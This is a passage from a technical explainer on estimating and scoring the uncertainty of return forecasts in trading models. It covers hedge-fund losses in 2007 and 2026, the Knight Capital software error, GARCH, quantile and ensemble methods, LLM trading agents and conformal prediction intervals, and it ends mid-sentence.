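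Testing the simulated stock strategy on an earlier crisis would have been falsely reassuring. The strategy showed no sign of stress in August 1998, when Russia's default led to huge losses at Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that traded mainly bonds. By 2007, far more money was in similar strategies. The two relevant categories of hedge fund in one database held a record of more than $160 billion at the start of that year, and the returns of different types of hedge fund had become more correlated.

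Those figures were outside the model's forecasting record. A trader could have seen from them that a rush to sell would be expensive, but not which week it would happen. A monitor that looks for model failure only in a model's own results would also miss such figures, and in August 2007 it would probably have raised the alarm only after the first large losses.

### October and November 2026

Market-neutral funds had another bad month in October 2026, as investors began to doubt the value of AI companies. The research firm PivotalPath's index of these funds fell 2.48%, its worst October on record, according to Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October*. The S&P 500 lost only 0.87%. The figures were still preliminary on 11 November.

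The loss was among the lowest 10% of the index's monthly returns over ten years. A month that bad comes about once a year on average, so "worst October" makes it sound more exceptional than it was. Any reasonable predictive distribution would have included it. The index is an imperfect measure of trading models, because people rather than programs choose the stocks at some market-neutral funds.

Hedge funds that follow systematic rules lost 3.6% in October, and funds whose managers pick stocks by studying companies lost 3.5%, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses*. The figures come from Goldman Sachs, which lends to hedge funds and handles their trades. October was the first month in which both groups lost more than 3% since Goldman began tracking them in 2016.

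On 22 October, the worst day, systematic funds lost 1.3%, stock pickers 1.4% and funds that combine many strategies 1.9%, the Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *高盛：全球对冲基金遭遇疫情以来最广泛回撤* (2026). It was the first day since the Covid pandemic on which all three groups fell by more than 1%. But for systematic funds, it was only the third-worst day since December 2023.

Chinese quantitative funds lost much more. Hedgeweek's *China quant hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October tech rout* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that all six types of long-only funds that China Merchants Futures tracks fell by more than 10% in October. Market-neutral strategies lost between 3% and 5%.

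Most of the loss at the long-only funds came from the market. Funds that track the CSI 1000, an index of smaller Chinese companies, fell 16.7%. No type of fund trailed its index by more than 4.4 percentage points, so the index accounts for at least 12 points of that fall. The rest reflects the funds' choice of stocks and is similar in size to the losses of the market-neutral funds, which try to cancel out the market's movement. The models' stock picks did badly that month, but some funds were still far ahead of their index for the year. Funds linked to the CSI 2000, for example, had beaten that index by 18.5 points, which is hard to reconcile with a complete and lasting model failure.

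The selling continued in November. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds cut equity risk at fastest pace in a decade* reported that equity hedge funds reduced their risk in the first week at the fastest pace in more than a decade. In the week to 20 November, hedge funds lost more than 3% on average, their worst week since April 2025, according to JPMorgan data in Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff*. The Nasdaq Composite fell 10% and the chipmaker Nvidia fell 23%. The article attributes the selling to doubts about AI companies' valuations and future profits, made worse by developments at Nvidia and the AI developer Anthropic's volatile stock-market debut.

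JPMorgan's average covers hedge funds of all kinds, so it does not show how much trading models lost that week. According to Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility*, price swings set off further selling by systematic strategies, some of which sell automatically when volatility rises.

News reports mostly attribute the October losses to crowding. Institutional Investor describes funds leaving popular AI positions and a reversal in the momentum trade (buying recent winners and shorting recent losers). Goldman's clients sold four dollars of existing holdings for every dollar of new short positions. According to HedgeCo's *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026), Goldman's three groups all fell by more than 0.8% on the same day three times between February and mid-October 2026, after never doing so between the pandemic and the end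 of 2025. In the same article, Bruno Schneller of the investment firm Erlen Capital concluded that much of the industry had been "trading the same underlying theme".

This evidence shows that the funds had similar positions, but it is weaker evidence of forced selling than the record of August 2007. That month, market-neutral funds lost money while the wider market was calm, and much of the loss reversed within days. In the autumn of 2026, the AI stocks were falling on bad news, so funds that owned them would have lost money together even if no lender had forced anyone to sell.

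The role of borrowing is also unclear. Hedgeweek reports that net leverage among Goldman's clients fell by 4.2 percentage points to 73.4% in October. Net leverage is the value of long positions minus the value of short positions, as a share of capital, so it measures market exposure rather than borrowing. A fund with $4 long and $4 short for each dollar of capital has a net leverage of zero.

The reversal in momentum suggests that some forecasts were wrong. But stock pickers lost about as much as systematic funds, so the cause is unlikely to be a weakness peculiar to statistical models. Not every model failed, either. Renaissance Technologies, one of the best-known quantitative firms, gained 6% in one of its stock funds, according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*. The same article reports that many quantitative funds lost about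 1%, much less than Goldman's figure of 3.6%, though the two figures may cover different groups of funds.

None of these reports mentions an operational error. Funds do not publish their daily positions, forecasts and loans, which a trader would need to determine how much of each fund's loss a better estimate of uncertainty could have prevented.

### Knight Capital's faulty software

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. The loss had nothing to do with a forecast. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail.

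Knight had written new code for the program that sent customers' orders to the exchanges. A technician installed it on seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth, which still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old code. When orders arrived with that setting, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth ran the old code.

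That code had originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped once an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and did not retest the old code. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders after a customer's order was complete. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders became more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unwanted long positions of about $3.5 billion and short positions of about $3.15 billion.

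An estimate of forecast uncertainty could not have prevented Knight's error, because the program was not predicting anything. Crowding did not cause it either, although Knight's own orders moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades while the price moved by more than 10%. The error was expensive because the positions were large, but Knight had never decided to take them. The company later paid $12 million to settle the case, according to an SEC press release (2013).

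Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but these were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated. At the average pace of those 45 minutes, the positions would have passed that limit in about one second, but exceeding it did not stop new orders.

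## Measuring how uncertain a return forecast is

A trading program has to measure how uncertain a forecast is before it can trade less on uncertain ones. Some methods measure volatility, while others measure estimation uncertainty. All of them learn from past data, so a trader can't rely on any of them to reveal model failure.

### Volatility models

Large price moves tend to come in clusters, so yesterday's move helps to predict the size of today's, though not its direction. GARCH(1,1), which Tim Bollerslev introduced in 1986, expresses this in one equation:

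σ²ₜ₊₁ = ω + α*e*²ₜ + βσ²ₜ

Here σ²ₜ is the forecast variance (the square of volatility) for day *t*, and *e*ₜ is that day's surprise, the return minus its expected value. The constants ω, α and β come from fitting the equation to past returns.

With returns in percent, plausible values are ω = 0.02, α = 0.08 and β = 0.90. Suppose the volatility forecast for today is 1% and the price unexpectedly falls by 4%. Tomorrow's variance is then 0.02 + 0.08 × 16 + 0.90 × 1 = 2.2, which is a volatility of about 1.5%. An unexpected rise of 4% would have the same effect. The expected variance then moves back towards its long-run level, ω/(1 − α − β) = 1, covering half the distance in about 34 trading days.

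GARCH measures volatility and nothing else. Tomorrow's figure is 1.5% whether the program's return forecast rests on thirty years of data or thirty days.

### Forecasting the whole distribution

A neural network can learn the spread of outcomes together with the expected return if it has more than one output. One option is to output quantiles. If the 5% quantile is −6%, the return should fall below −6% one time in twenty. To train such a network, researchers use the pinball loss. For a quantile level τ, a forecast quantile *q* and a realised return *r*, it is

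τ(*r* − *q*) if *r* is above *q*, and (1 − τ)(*q* − *r*) if *r* is below *q*.

If the forecast 5% quantile is −6%, a return of 2% gives a quantile loss of 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, and a return of −10% gives 0.95 × 4 = 3.8. Each percentage point below the quantile adds 19 times as much loss as a point above it. The average loss is therefore lowest when 95% of returns are above the quantile and 5% are below it, a ratio of 19 to 1.

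Baruník, Hronec and Tobek (2025), in *Forecasting stock return distributions around the globe with quantile neural networks*, trained a network to predict 37 quantiles of each stock's return over the next 22 trading days. The network first predicts the quantiles relative to the current average volatility of stocks, then scales them up or down. For US stocks between 1995 and 2018, its average pinball loss was 4% lower than GARCH's, and 2% lower among the most heavily traded stocks.

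The distribution also produced a better point forecast. The expected return calculated from the quantiles had an out-of-sample R² of 1.63% for all US stocks, against 0.65% for a network trained to predict the expected return directly. The two networks also differed in design, so the use of quantiles may not explain all of the improvement.

Another option is a mixture density, a weighted sum of several bell curves. The network outputs the centre, width and weight of each curve, and is trained to make the observed returns as probable as possible. Suppose the forecast gives a 90% weight to an ordinary month, with an average return of 0.5% and a volatility of 3%, and a 10% weight to a bad one, with an average of −3% and a volatility of 9%. The chance of losing more than 12% is then about 1.6%. Under a single bell curve with the same overall average and volatility, it would be 0.2%.

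Quantiles and mixtures mainly capture volatility, including its asymmetry. The network still outputs a spread for inputs unlike anything in the training data, but the data doesn't support that spread.

### Bayesian models, dropout and ensembles

Bayesian models address estimation uncertainty directly. They start from a prior, a distribution describing what the researcher believes before seeing the data, and use the data to update it to a posterior.

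For example, a researcher's prior for a stock's expected weekly return might have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The stock's average return over 100 weeks is 0.3%, with a standard error of 0.4 points. Bayes' rule weights each source by one over its squared uncertainty, which gives 25 for the prior and 6.25 for the data. The posterior mean is 6.25 × 0.3/31.25 = 0.06%. The posterior standard deviation, which measures the estimation uncertainty, is 1/√31.25 = 0.18 points. Both results depend on the prior. A researcher who began with a standard deviation of 0.4 points would end with a mean of 0.15% and an uncertainty of 0.28 points.

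A neural network may have millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and nobody can calculate the exact posterior for all of them. Monte Carlo dropout approximates the posterior with little computation. The program switches off a random selection of the network's units, makes a forecast, and repeats this many times. The standard deviation of these forecasts is the estimate of uncertainty.

The measured uncertainty depends on the share of units that the developer chooses to switch off. For example, a forecast of 15 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) might be the sum of three units' contributions, 20, −10 and 5. If each unit has a 20% chance of being off, and the program scales up the others to keep the average at 15, the standard deviation is 11 basis points. If the chance is 50%, the standard deviation is 23, even though the data and the weights are the same.

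*Trading with the Devil* (Zhang, 2025) uses dropout to measure the uncertainty of whole strategies. Zhang runs many dropout versions of a trading model through a historical simulation and takes the variance of their returns as the epistemic part of the risk. This relies on the assumption that competition quickly removes any aleatoric uncertainty that traders can observe. Volatility is a difficult case for that assumption because traders can observe it, yet it persists.

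An ensemble is more expensive but simpler. The developer trains several models separately, from different random starting points or on different samples of the data, and compares their forecasts. Suppose five models forecast returns of 10, 30, −20, 40 and 15 basis points for stock X, and each gives a volatility of 150. The average forecast is 15, and the forecasts' standard deviation, or disagreement, is about 20. The variances add up:

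total variance = 150² + 20.5² = 22,920

The total spread is the square root, about 151. For comparison, five models might forecast almost the same return for stock Y:

| In basis points | Stock X | Stock Y |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 10, 30, −20, 40, 15 | 13, 14, 15, 16, 17 |
| Average forecast | 15 | 15 |
| Disagreement | 20 | 1.4 |
| Total spread | 151 | 150 |
| 95% interval | −282 to 312 | −279 to 309 |

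The models disagree about whether stock X will rise, yet its interval is only 1% wider than stock Y's. The width of the interval is therefore almost no help in judging whether the forecast can be trusted. If stock Y's volatility doubled, its interval would double in width, although the models would agree as closely as before. A program that needs both kinds of uncertainty must therefore store the volatility (150) and the disagreement between models (20) as separate numbers.

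Disagreement between models can also understate the uncertainty. If all five models learned from the same unusually good decade, they will all overestimate the return and may agree closely. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about ensembles whose members are too alike. Researchers have also derived standard errors for neural-network forecasts, which, like disagreement, measure how uncertain a forecast is.

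### A second model for the first one's errors

Direct error prediction estimates uncertainty from a model's past errors rather than from disagreement among forecasts. A researcher trains the forecasting model on early data, uses it to forecast a later period held out of training, and records the size of each error. A second model then learns which inputs led to large errors.

The second model learns the total error, which includes volatility. To isolate the estimation error, the researcher has to subtract the volatility part, which is very hard with returns. Suppose volatility is 150 basis points and the forecast is typically 20 basis points away from the true expected return. The average squared error is 22,500 + 400 = 22,900. If the researcher's volatility estimate is 1% too low, subtracting its square leaves 848 instead of 400. If it is 1% too high, the result is negative. Sanderink's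 work on AI-related stocks applies direct error prediction to rankings instead of returns.

### How to score a predictive distribution

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Researchers often check it by measuring coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. A 90% interval should contain about 90% of outcomes.

Correct average coverage is a weak requirement. A stock might have an average return of zero and a volatility of 1% on half of all days and 3% on the rest. A program that always used an interval of ±3.85% would cover 90% of returns overall, but nearly 100% on calm days and 80% on volatile ones. A program that distinguished between the two kinds of day could use ±1.6% and ±4.9%, which would cover 90% of returns on both and be 15% narrower on average. Statisticians call narrowness sharpness, and prefer the sharper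 of two calibrated forecasts.

A single score can reward calibration and sharpness together. The pinball loss does this for one quantile. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does it for the whole distribution:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1[*x* ≥ *r*])² d*x*

*F*(*x*) is the forecast probability of a return of *x* or less, and the second term is 1 where *x* is at least the realised return *r* and 0 elsewhere. A lower CRPS is better. The CRPS equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels, and for a point forecast it is the absolute error.

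If returns follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a volatility of 4%, a forecast with exactly this distribution has an average CRPS of 2.26. An overconfident forecast with half the correct volatility scores worse, at 2.44, as does an overly cautious one with double the correct volatility, at 2.62.

An average score can still hide long bad stretches. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) treats a model's advantage over a benchmark in each period as an investment return, and calculates the Sharpe ratio and drawdown of those returns. In its tests on US economic data, several models had lower average errors than professional forecasters for near-term economic growth, but the professionals were far more reliable because they rarely made very large mistakes.

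### Good uncertainty and useful uncertainty

An uncertainty estimate can match what happens without improving a decision. A program that forecasts the same distribution every day, taken from decades of past returns, may be well calibrated on average, but it gives no reason to buy on one day and sell on another.

Scores such as the CRPS are hardly affected by errors in the expected return, which determines whether a trade makes money. In the example with a volatility of 4%, suppose the program puts the expected return at 0.3% when it is really zero. The average CRPS is only 0.3% higher than it would be with the correct expected return. A researcher comparing scores would probably not notice the error, even though it makes a worthless trade look profitable.

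Estimation uncertainty is also hard to check, because nobody observes the true expected return. A researcher can count how often returns fall inside an interval, but not how often the true expected return does. The researcher can only test indirectly, by checking whether forecasts with little disagreement have smaller errors. Suppose disagreement perfectly indicates the size of the error, so that forecasts like those for stock X are off by 20 basis points and those like stock Y's by 1.4. With a volatility of 150 basis points, the researcher would need about 51,000 independent returns in each group for the difference in squared errors to reach two standard errors. For daily returns on one pair of stocks, that is about 200 years. Testing many stocks at once helps, but less than the same number of independent returns would, because stock returns move together.

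A forecast's usefulness also depends on the decision it informs. When Baruník and colleagues bought the tenth of all US stocks with the highest forecast 60% quantile and shorted the tenth with the lowest, they earned 5.6% a month. Sorting by the 5% quantile earned 1.3% a month, which was not statistically significant. A forecast of the 5% quantile is much more useful for estimating how much a position could lose than for choosing which stock to buy.

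### What "Heads, Not Backbones" found

*Heads, Not Backbones* (He and Zhang, 2026) compared the benefit of a better predictive distribution with that of a better network. The main data were 1,832 monthly returns from a series that extends the S&P 500 back to 1871 and ends in 2023. The paper tested four neural-network designs, each with three types of output: a point forecast, one bell curve, and a mixture of four bell curves. To score the point forecasts as distributions, He and Zhang added a bell curve as wide as the model's errors in training. The walk-forward test had five test periods of 128 months each.

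Replacing the point forecast with one bell curve improved the CRPS by 1.3%, and the mixture improved it by another 2.4%, averaged over the networks and over horizons of one to twelve months. Changing the network usually had a smaller effect. The test found no significant difference in squared error between any of the 12 combinations, so the better distributions did not come with better forecasts of the expected return.

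Coverage also improved. One month ahead, the 95% intervals contained 92.5% of outcomes with the point forecasts, 93.3% with one bell curve and 94.0% with the mixture. The paper labels these figures 2014 to 2024, which would mean the mixture's intervals contained the outcome in about two more months than the point forecasts' intervals did. Elsewhere the paper reports that the point forecasts' 90% intervals contained 96% of outcomes. A 95% interval cannot contain fewer outcomes than the 90% interval inside it, so this figure and the 92.5% must come from different samples or calculations.

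In the tails, the mixture's pinball loss was 8.9% lower than the point forecasts' at the 5% quantile but 7.2% higher at the 1% quantile. He and Zhang say the 1% result was worse because even a mixture of bell curves gives too little probability to the most extreme losses. The evidence is limited, because only about six of the 640 test months should fall below a correct 1% quantile. The choice of network mattered here too. With one design, TimesNet, the mixture raised the predicted average loss in the worst 2.5% of months from 9.8% to 14.0%.

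He and Zhang emphasise the mixture's value in crises. With TimesNet, it beat a single bell curve by 13.9% in the 1970s at a twelve-month horizon, and by 6.9% during the Covid pandemic at six months. But in the 2008 financial crisis, at one month, it was 5.3% worse. On other data, it helped with daily S&P 500 returns and the VIX, but did not clearly help with Treasury yields or the euro-dollar exchange rate.

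Combining GARCH, the older volatility model, with a mixture improved the CRPS by 12.9% at one month, twice the improvement from the best neural network. At six months, the combination was 50% worse than the baseline because its volatility forecast had drifted back to the long-run average.

The trading test lost money in every variant. The rule was

position = −sign(forecast)/(90% quantile − 10% quantile)

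with a limit of ten times capital in either direction and a delay of one month. Annual returns were between −41% and −50%, with Sharpe ratios from −0.44 to −0.62. Buying and holding the index returned 8.0% a year, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.64.

The minus sign explains most of this. It makes the program bet against its own forecast, on the theory that returns tend to reverse. All four networks with point forecasts got the direction right in exactly 61.4% of months, which suggests that they almost always predicted a rise. The rule would then have been short nearly all the time in a market that usually rose. The positions were also very large. With typical forecast errors of 3.5% a month, the two quantiles are about 0.09 apart, and dividing by 0.09 takes the position to its limit of ten times capital.

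Without the minus sign, the Sharpe ratios would have been roughly 0.44 to 0.62, still no better than holding the index. The test therefore supports He and Zhang's warning that better distributions do not automatically lead to profits, but it does not show whether they could improve position sizes under a sensible rule.

### Time-series foundation models

A time-series foundation model learns from a huge collection of series, such as traffic and electricity demand, and then forecasts new series without further training. Most recent models output a distribution, as quantiles, a density or a set of simulated paths.

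*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025), an early study of their calibration, found that five such models were consistently better calibrated than two simpler baselines and had no general tendency to be over- or underconfident.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested 14 models on 55 general datasets. It measured the gap between each quantile's stated probability and the share of outcomes that fell below that quantile. The average gap was 40% larger when calculated separately for each forecast step than when all steps were pooled, because pooling let errors at different steps cancel out. The 80% intervals from the worst model, Sundial, contained only 40% of outcomes.

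A simple repair is to relabel the quantiles after checking early forecasts against outcomes. If 15% of outcomes fall below the stated 10% quantile, the program relabels it as the 15% quantile. This reduced the pooled error by 37%, but it reduced the error measured separately for each step by only 19%. One relabelling shifts all forecasts in the same direction, so it cannot correct intervals that are too wide on calm days and too narrow on volatile ones. Conformal methods also adjust intervals using past errors, and some guarantee a level of average coverage.

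Neither study focused on stock returns. Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, tested foundation models on daily returns but judged them by their point forecasts and the resulting portfolios. One widely used model, Chronos, had an out-of-sample R² of −47% when given five days of past returns and −1.4% when given 512. A conventional model built from decision trees stayed between −0.25% and −0.03%. Training Chronos from scratch on financial data made its portfolios much more competitive before trading costs. Rahimikia and colleagues caution that good scores on general benchmarks, including scores for predicted distributions, do not necessarily bring economic value.

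### Language-model trading agents

Some trading programs now use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to read news and prices and choose trades. These programs can output a confidence level in words or as a percentage. Developers can sometimes also see the probability the model assigned to each word of its answer. Zhao and colleagues warn that confidence scores like these may not be calibrated.

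Another approach is to ask a model the same question repeatedly and count how often its answer changes. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) did this with 280 recorded market situations, running each three times and requiring a trade every time. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of cases, and two Qwen 3.7 models changed theirs in 90% to 95%. No model chose better than chance, so the more consistent model was no more accurate in this test.

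Tests on other tasks also show that consistent answers are not necessarily accurate. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes an experiment that reran financial agents more than 4,700 times on identical inputs. Small models were almost perfectly consistent but right only 20% to 42% of the time. The most advanced models were consistent in 50% to 96% of cases. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents judged whether simulated data contained a predictable return. With the three strongest models, two runs on the same data reached different conclusions 12% to 20% of the time.

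Developers control part of this instability through a setting called temperature, which determines how randomly the model chooses its words. Barton and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6. In *Who Should Be on the Panel?* (2026), a temperature of zero and specially configured servers produced identical replies in more than 99.8% of calls. Without such servers, replies may differ even at a temperature of zero. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) points to tiny rounding differences that can change one early trade and, as a result, all later ones. As with dropout, the variation between runs therefore partly reflects a developer's choice. Measured disagreement can also be zero when an agent gives the same wrong answer every time.

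Variation between runs can also be small compared with the market's swings. In *EvolveTrade* (2026), a basic agent's Sharpe ratio averaged 1.55 in January 2025 and 5.88 in September, with standard deviations between runs of 0.14 and 0.63. Agreement between three runs in a good month is therefore weak evidence of how the agent will perform in the next.

Different agents can serve as a kind of ensemble. *TrustTrade* (2026) found that agents often made different trades under identical market conditions, and it uses agreement between models to filter out unreliable information before trading.

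An agent's orders may not reflect uncertainty. Barton and colleagues examined 6,400 positions in cryptocurrency and other derivatives, mostly in simulated accounts with live prices. The median leverage was 5 in both the calmest and the most volatile markets, although volatility differed almost sixfold. Leverage mainly followed the user's chosen risk setting. Some prompts told agents to work out how far the price could move before they lost their stake. Agents that stated this distance took positions of the same size as the others but lost their stake more often, in 5.8% of cases against 1.2%. Barton and colleagues suspect that such statements were a sign of aggressive trading.

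Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap in research on financial foundation models. An agent might retrieve a company's earnings report, interpret its profit guidance, forecast the share price and place an order, and each step can introduce a different kind of error. Of the 24 studies in their survey, which covers work up to July 2026, only two dealt with more than one type of financial task. None traced uncertainty about the evidence or the reasoning through to the forecast and then to a trade with realistic constraints. Zhao and colleagues used strict criteria and do not claim that no such work exists.

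A made-up case shows why the link matters. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the agent has read the guidance correctly. The stock's expected return is 0.5% if it has and −0.8% if it has not, so the overall expected return is 0.8 × 0.5% − 0.2 × 0.8% = 0.24%. An agent that passes on only its interpretation will trade on 0.5%, about twice the correct figure, and even a perfectly calibrated volatility forecast would not correct this.

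## Prediction intervals with coverage guarantees

The tests of foundation models showed that an interval's stated coverage can be badly wrong. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use a model's past errors to set the width of its intervals. It works with any forecasting model and, under one assumption, guarantees the stated coverage even if the model is poor and returns do not follow a bell curve.

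### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version divides the historical data into two parts. The researcher fits the model on the first part and uses it to forecast the second, the calibration set. The absolute errors on the calibration set then determine the interval.

Suppose the single-stock program has 99 calibration weeks. It sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest and finds that the 90th is 6.6 percentage points. This week's forecast is 0.3%, so the 90% interval runs from −6.3% to 6.9%. In general, with *n* calibration errors and a target coverage of 1 − α, where α is the share of misses the trader accepts, the program uses the error with rank (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up. This α is unrelated to an investor's alpha or the constant in GARCH.

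The guarantee comes from a counting argument. This week's error will be the 100th. If it is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In that case it is no larger than 6.6 points, and the return falls inside the interval. The argument does not depend on the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the forecasts, although a worse model would have larger errors and therefore wider intervals.

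The argument requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probabilities. Independent draws from an unchanging distribution are exchangeable, but time series usually are not because their order carries information, as Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*.

Even with exchangeable errors, the 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the program might have had. For a single set of 99 errors, the true coverage typically lies between 87% and 93%.

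The basic method gives every week an interval of the same width. A common refinement divides each past error by that week's volatility forecast, then ranks the ratios. If the 90th smallest ratio is 1.65, the interval is ±6.6 points when forecast volatility is 4% and ±13.2 points when it is 8%. Another refinement moves a model's forecast quantiles outwards or inwards until they would have covered the right share of calibration outcomes. Neither refinement separates volatility from estimation uncertainty.

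### What a change in the market does to coverage

If the stock's volatility doubles from 4% to 8%, the fixed interval of ±6.6 points contains only 59% of returns. The calibration errors come from calm weeks, so a new error from a more volatile week is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

A model can fail while coverage stays almost unchanged. If volatility stays at 4% but the true expected return becomes −0.3% instead of 0.3%, coverage falls by less than half a percentage point. A trader who monitors coverage would probably notice a rise in volatility but miss this failure of the forecast.

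Dependence between one period and the next reduces average coverage little if the overall pattern stays the same. In *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data*, Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2022) simulated series in which each value was a fixed multiple of the previous one plus new noise. With a multiple of 0.99, 90% intervals still covered more than 89% of outcomes. Coverage dropped to 81% only when the multiple reached 0.999.

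A lasting shift is more damaging. Stocker and colleagues used 300 simulated observations to fit a model, 300 to calibrate it and 300 to test it. When the average rose by one standard deviation at the start of the test period, coverage fell from 90% to about 84%. Using only the last 50 calibration errors lowered coverage further, to 81%, because those errors also came from before the shift. Two schemes that gave more weight to recent errors stayed near 90%, which is puzzling because, according to the paper, they also used only errors from before the shift.

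### Adaptive conformal inference

A program can also adjust its intervals after seeing whether they worked. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed the following rule:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

The target miss rate α stays fixed, while αₜ is the miss rate the program uses to build the interval on day *t*. The term errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. The step size γ controls how strongly the program reacts.

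With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.05, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.045 and each success raises it by 0.005. Three misses in a row have this effect:

| Day | αₜ | Interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90% | Miss |
| 2 | 0.055 | 94.5% | Miss |
| 3 | 0.010 | 99% | Miss |
| 4 | −0.035 | Infinite | Inside |

No finite interval can have a miss rate below zero, so on day 4 the program uses an interval that contains every possible return. It needs seven successes to bring αₜ back to zero, so the interval stays infinite for seven trading days. An infinite interval cannot miss, but it does nothing for the portfolio unless another rule reduces the position when the interval widens. (A later section describes a null result for trading rules based on the width of conformal intervals.)

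A smaller step size avoids such jumps but slows the adjustment. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès use in their experiments, αₜ falls below zero only after 23 misses in a row.

In exchange for this feedback, the method has a guarantee that does not require exchangeability. Over *T* days, whatever the market does, the observed miss rate differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(*T*γ)

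For 250 days, with α₁ = 0.10 and γ = 0.05, the bound is 0.95/12.5 = 0.076, or 7.6 percentage points, so the miss rate must lie between 2.4% and 17.6%.

The proof is short. Adding up the daily changes gives

αₜ at the end = α₁ + γ(α*T* − number of misses)

αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, because an infinite interval always contains the outcome and an empty one never does. In the example, the number of misses can therefore be at most 3 above the expected 25, or at most 19 below it. The published formula uses the larger gap, 19 out of 250 or 7.6%, so the limit on excess misses is tighter than the formula suggests.

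With γ = 0.005, the formula gives 72 percentage points for 250 days, which is almost meaningless. Reaching 7.6 points would take about nine and a half years. The same proof limits the misses in one year to 46 instead of 28, so coverage could be as low as 82%.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of individual stocks, measured as the squared return. They fitted a GARCH model to the previous 1,250 trading days and aimed for 90% coverage. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae in 2008, coverage was far from the target with a fixed α but stayed close to it with the adaptive intervals. The adaptive method did well on all 12 stocks tested, though the paper's main chart shows only four, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them.

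The test measured coverage over 500-day windows. A run of 25 misses would lower a window's coverage by only five percentage points, so the result is weak evidence about any particular week of the crisis.

### Ninety per cent on average, zero in a crash

The main objection to these guarantees is that they concern average coverage. A program that misses on 25 days out of 250 has 90% coverage, even if all 25 misses fall in the same five-week crash and coverage during the crash is zero. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the online method's guarantee as weaker than the original one because it holds only on average over the stream of data.

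The timing of misses matters to a trader. If each miss costs 3% of capital, 25 in a row reduce $100,000 to about $47,000. The same losses spread over a year would have the same total effect, but gains in between would make the drawdown smaller, and a lender would be less likely to force a sale at the bottom.

Adaptive conformal inference limits a run of consecutive misses, but how soon depends on the step size. Starting from αₜ = 0.10, a step size of 0.05 would produce an infinite interval after three misses in a row. With a step size of 0.005, the run could reach 23 misses first, out of the 25 expected for the year.

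Average coverage also doesn't distinguish misses above the interval from misses below it. In *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees*, Cuonzo and Deliu (2026) simulated data with occasional large losses and no comparably large gains. A standard 90% interval covered 90.5% of outcomes, but practically all the misses were on the losing side. A trader who expected a 5% chance of an outcome below the interval would have faced a 9.5% chance.

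Cuonzo and Deliu instead calibrate the lower and upper limits separately, using only the errors in the relevant direction. In the same simulation, this reduced the chance of the outcome falling below the interval to 4.8% and made the interval 15% wider. The method corrects how often misses fall on each side of the interval, but it doesn't correct when they occur.

### Giving more weight to similar days

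One reply to the crash objection is to give more weight to past errors from recent days, or from days when the market resembled today's. The program then chooses the interval width that covers 90% of the total weight instead of 90% of the errors.

For example, a calibration set might contain 90 calm days with a volatility of 1% and 10 turbulent days with a volatility of 3%. With equal weights, the 90% interval is about ±1.9%, which would cover only 48% of returns on a turbulent day. If today is turbulent and the program gives each calm day one tenth the weight of a turbulent day, the interval widens to about ±3.9% and covers 81%.

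Ignoring the calm days altogether would bring coverage to about 90%, but the interval would depend on only ten errors, and one unusual day could determine its width. Researchers monitor this risk with the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², where *w* is the weight of each error. In the example, it falls from 100 with equal weights to 33 with the reduced weights, and to 10 without the calm days.

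Weighting also requires the program to identify the current regime. If the market was calm until yesterday, the program gives the most weight to calm days, so its interval for the first day of a crash is narrow.

### Conformal Value-at-Risk

For traders, the most relevant test of weighting concerns Value-at-Risk (VaR), the loss a portfolio should exceed with only a small, stated probability. A $100,000 portfolio with a one-day 99% VaR of 3% should lose more than $3,000 on only one day in 100, and such a day is called a breach. Banks whose models have too many breaches in a year must hold more capital against trading losses.

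Schmitt (2026), in *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets*, starts with an ordinary VaR forecast and adds a buffer. For each past day, the method records how far the loss was above or below the forecast. The buffer is a weighted quantile of these differences, where the weight of day *i* is

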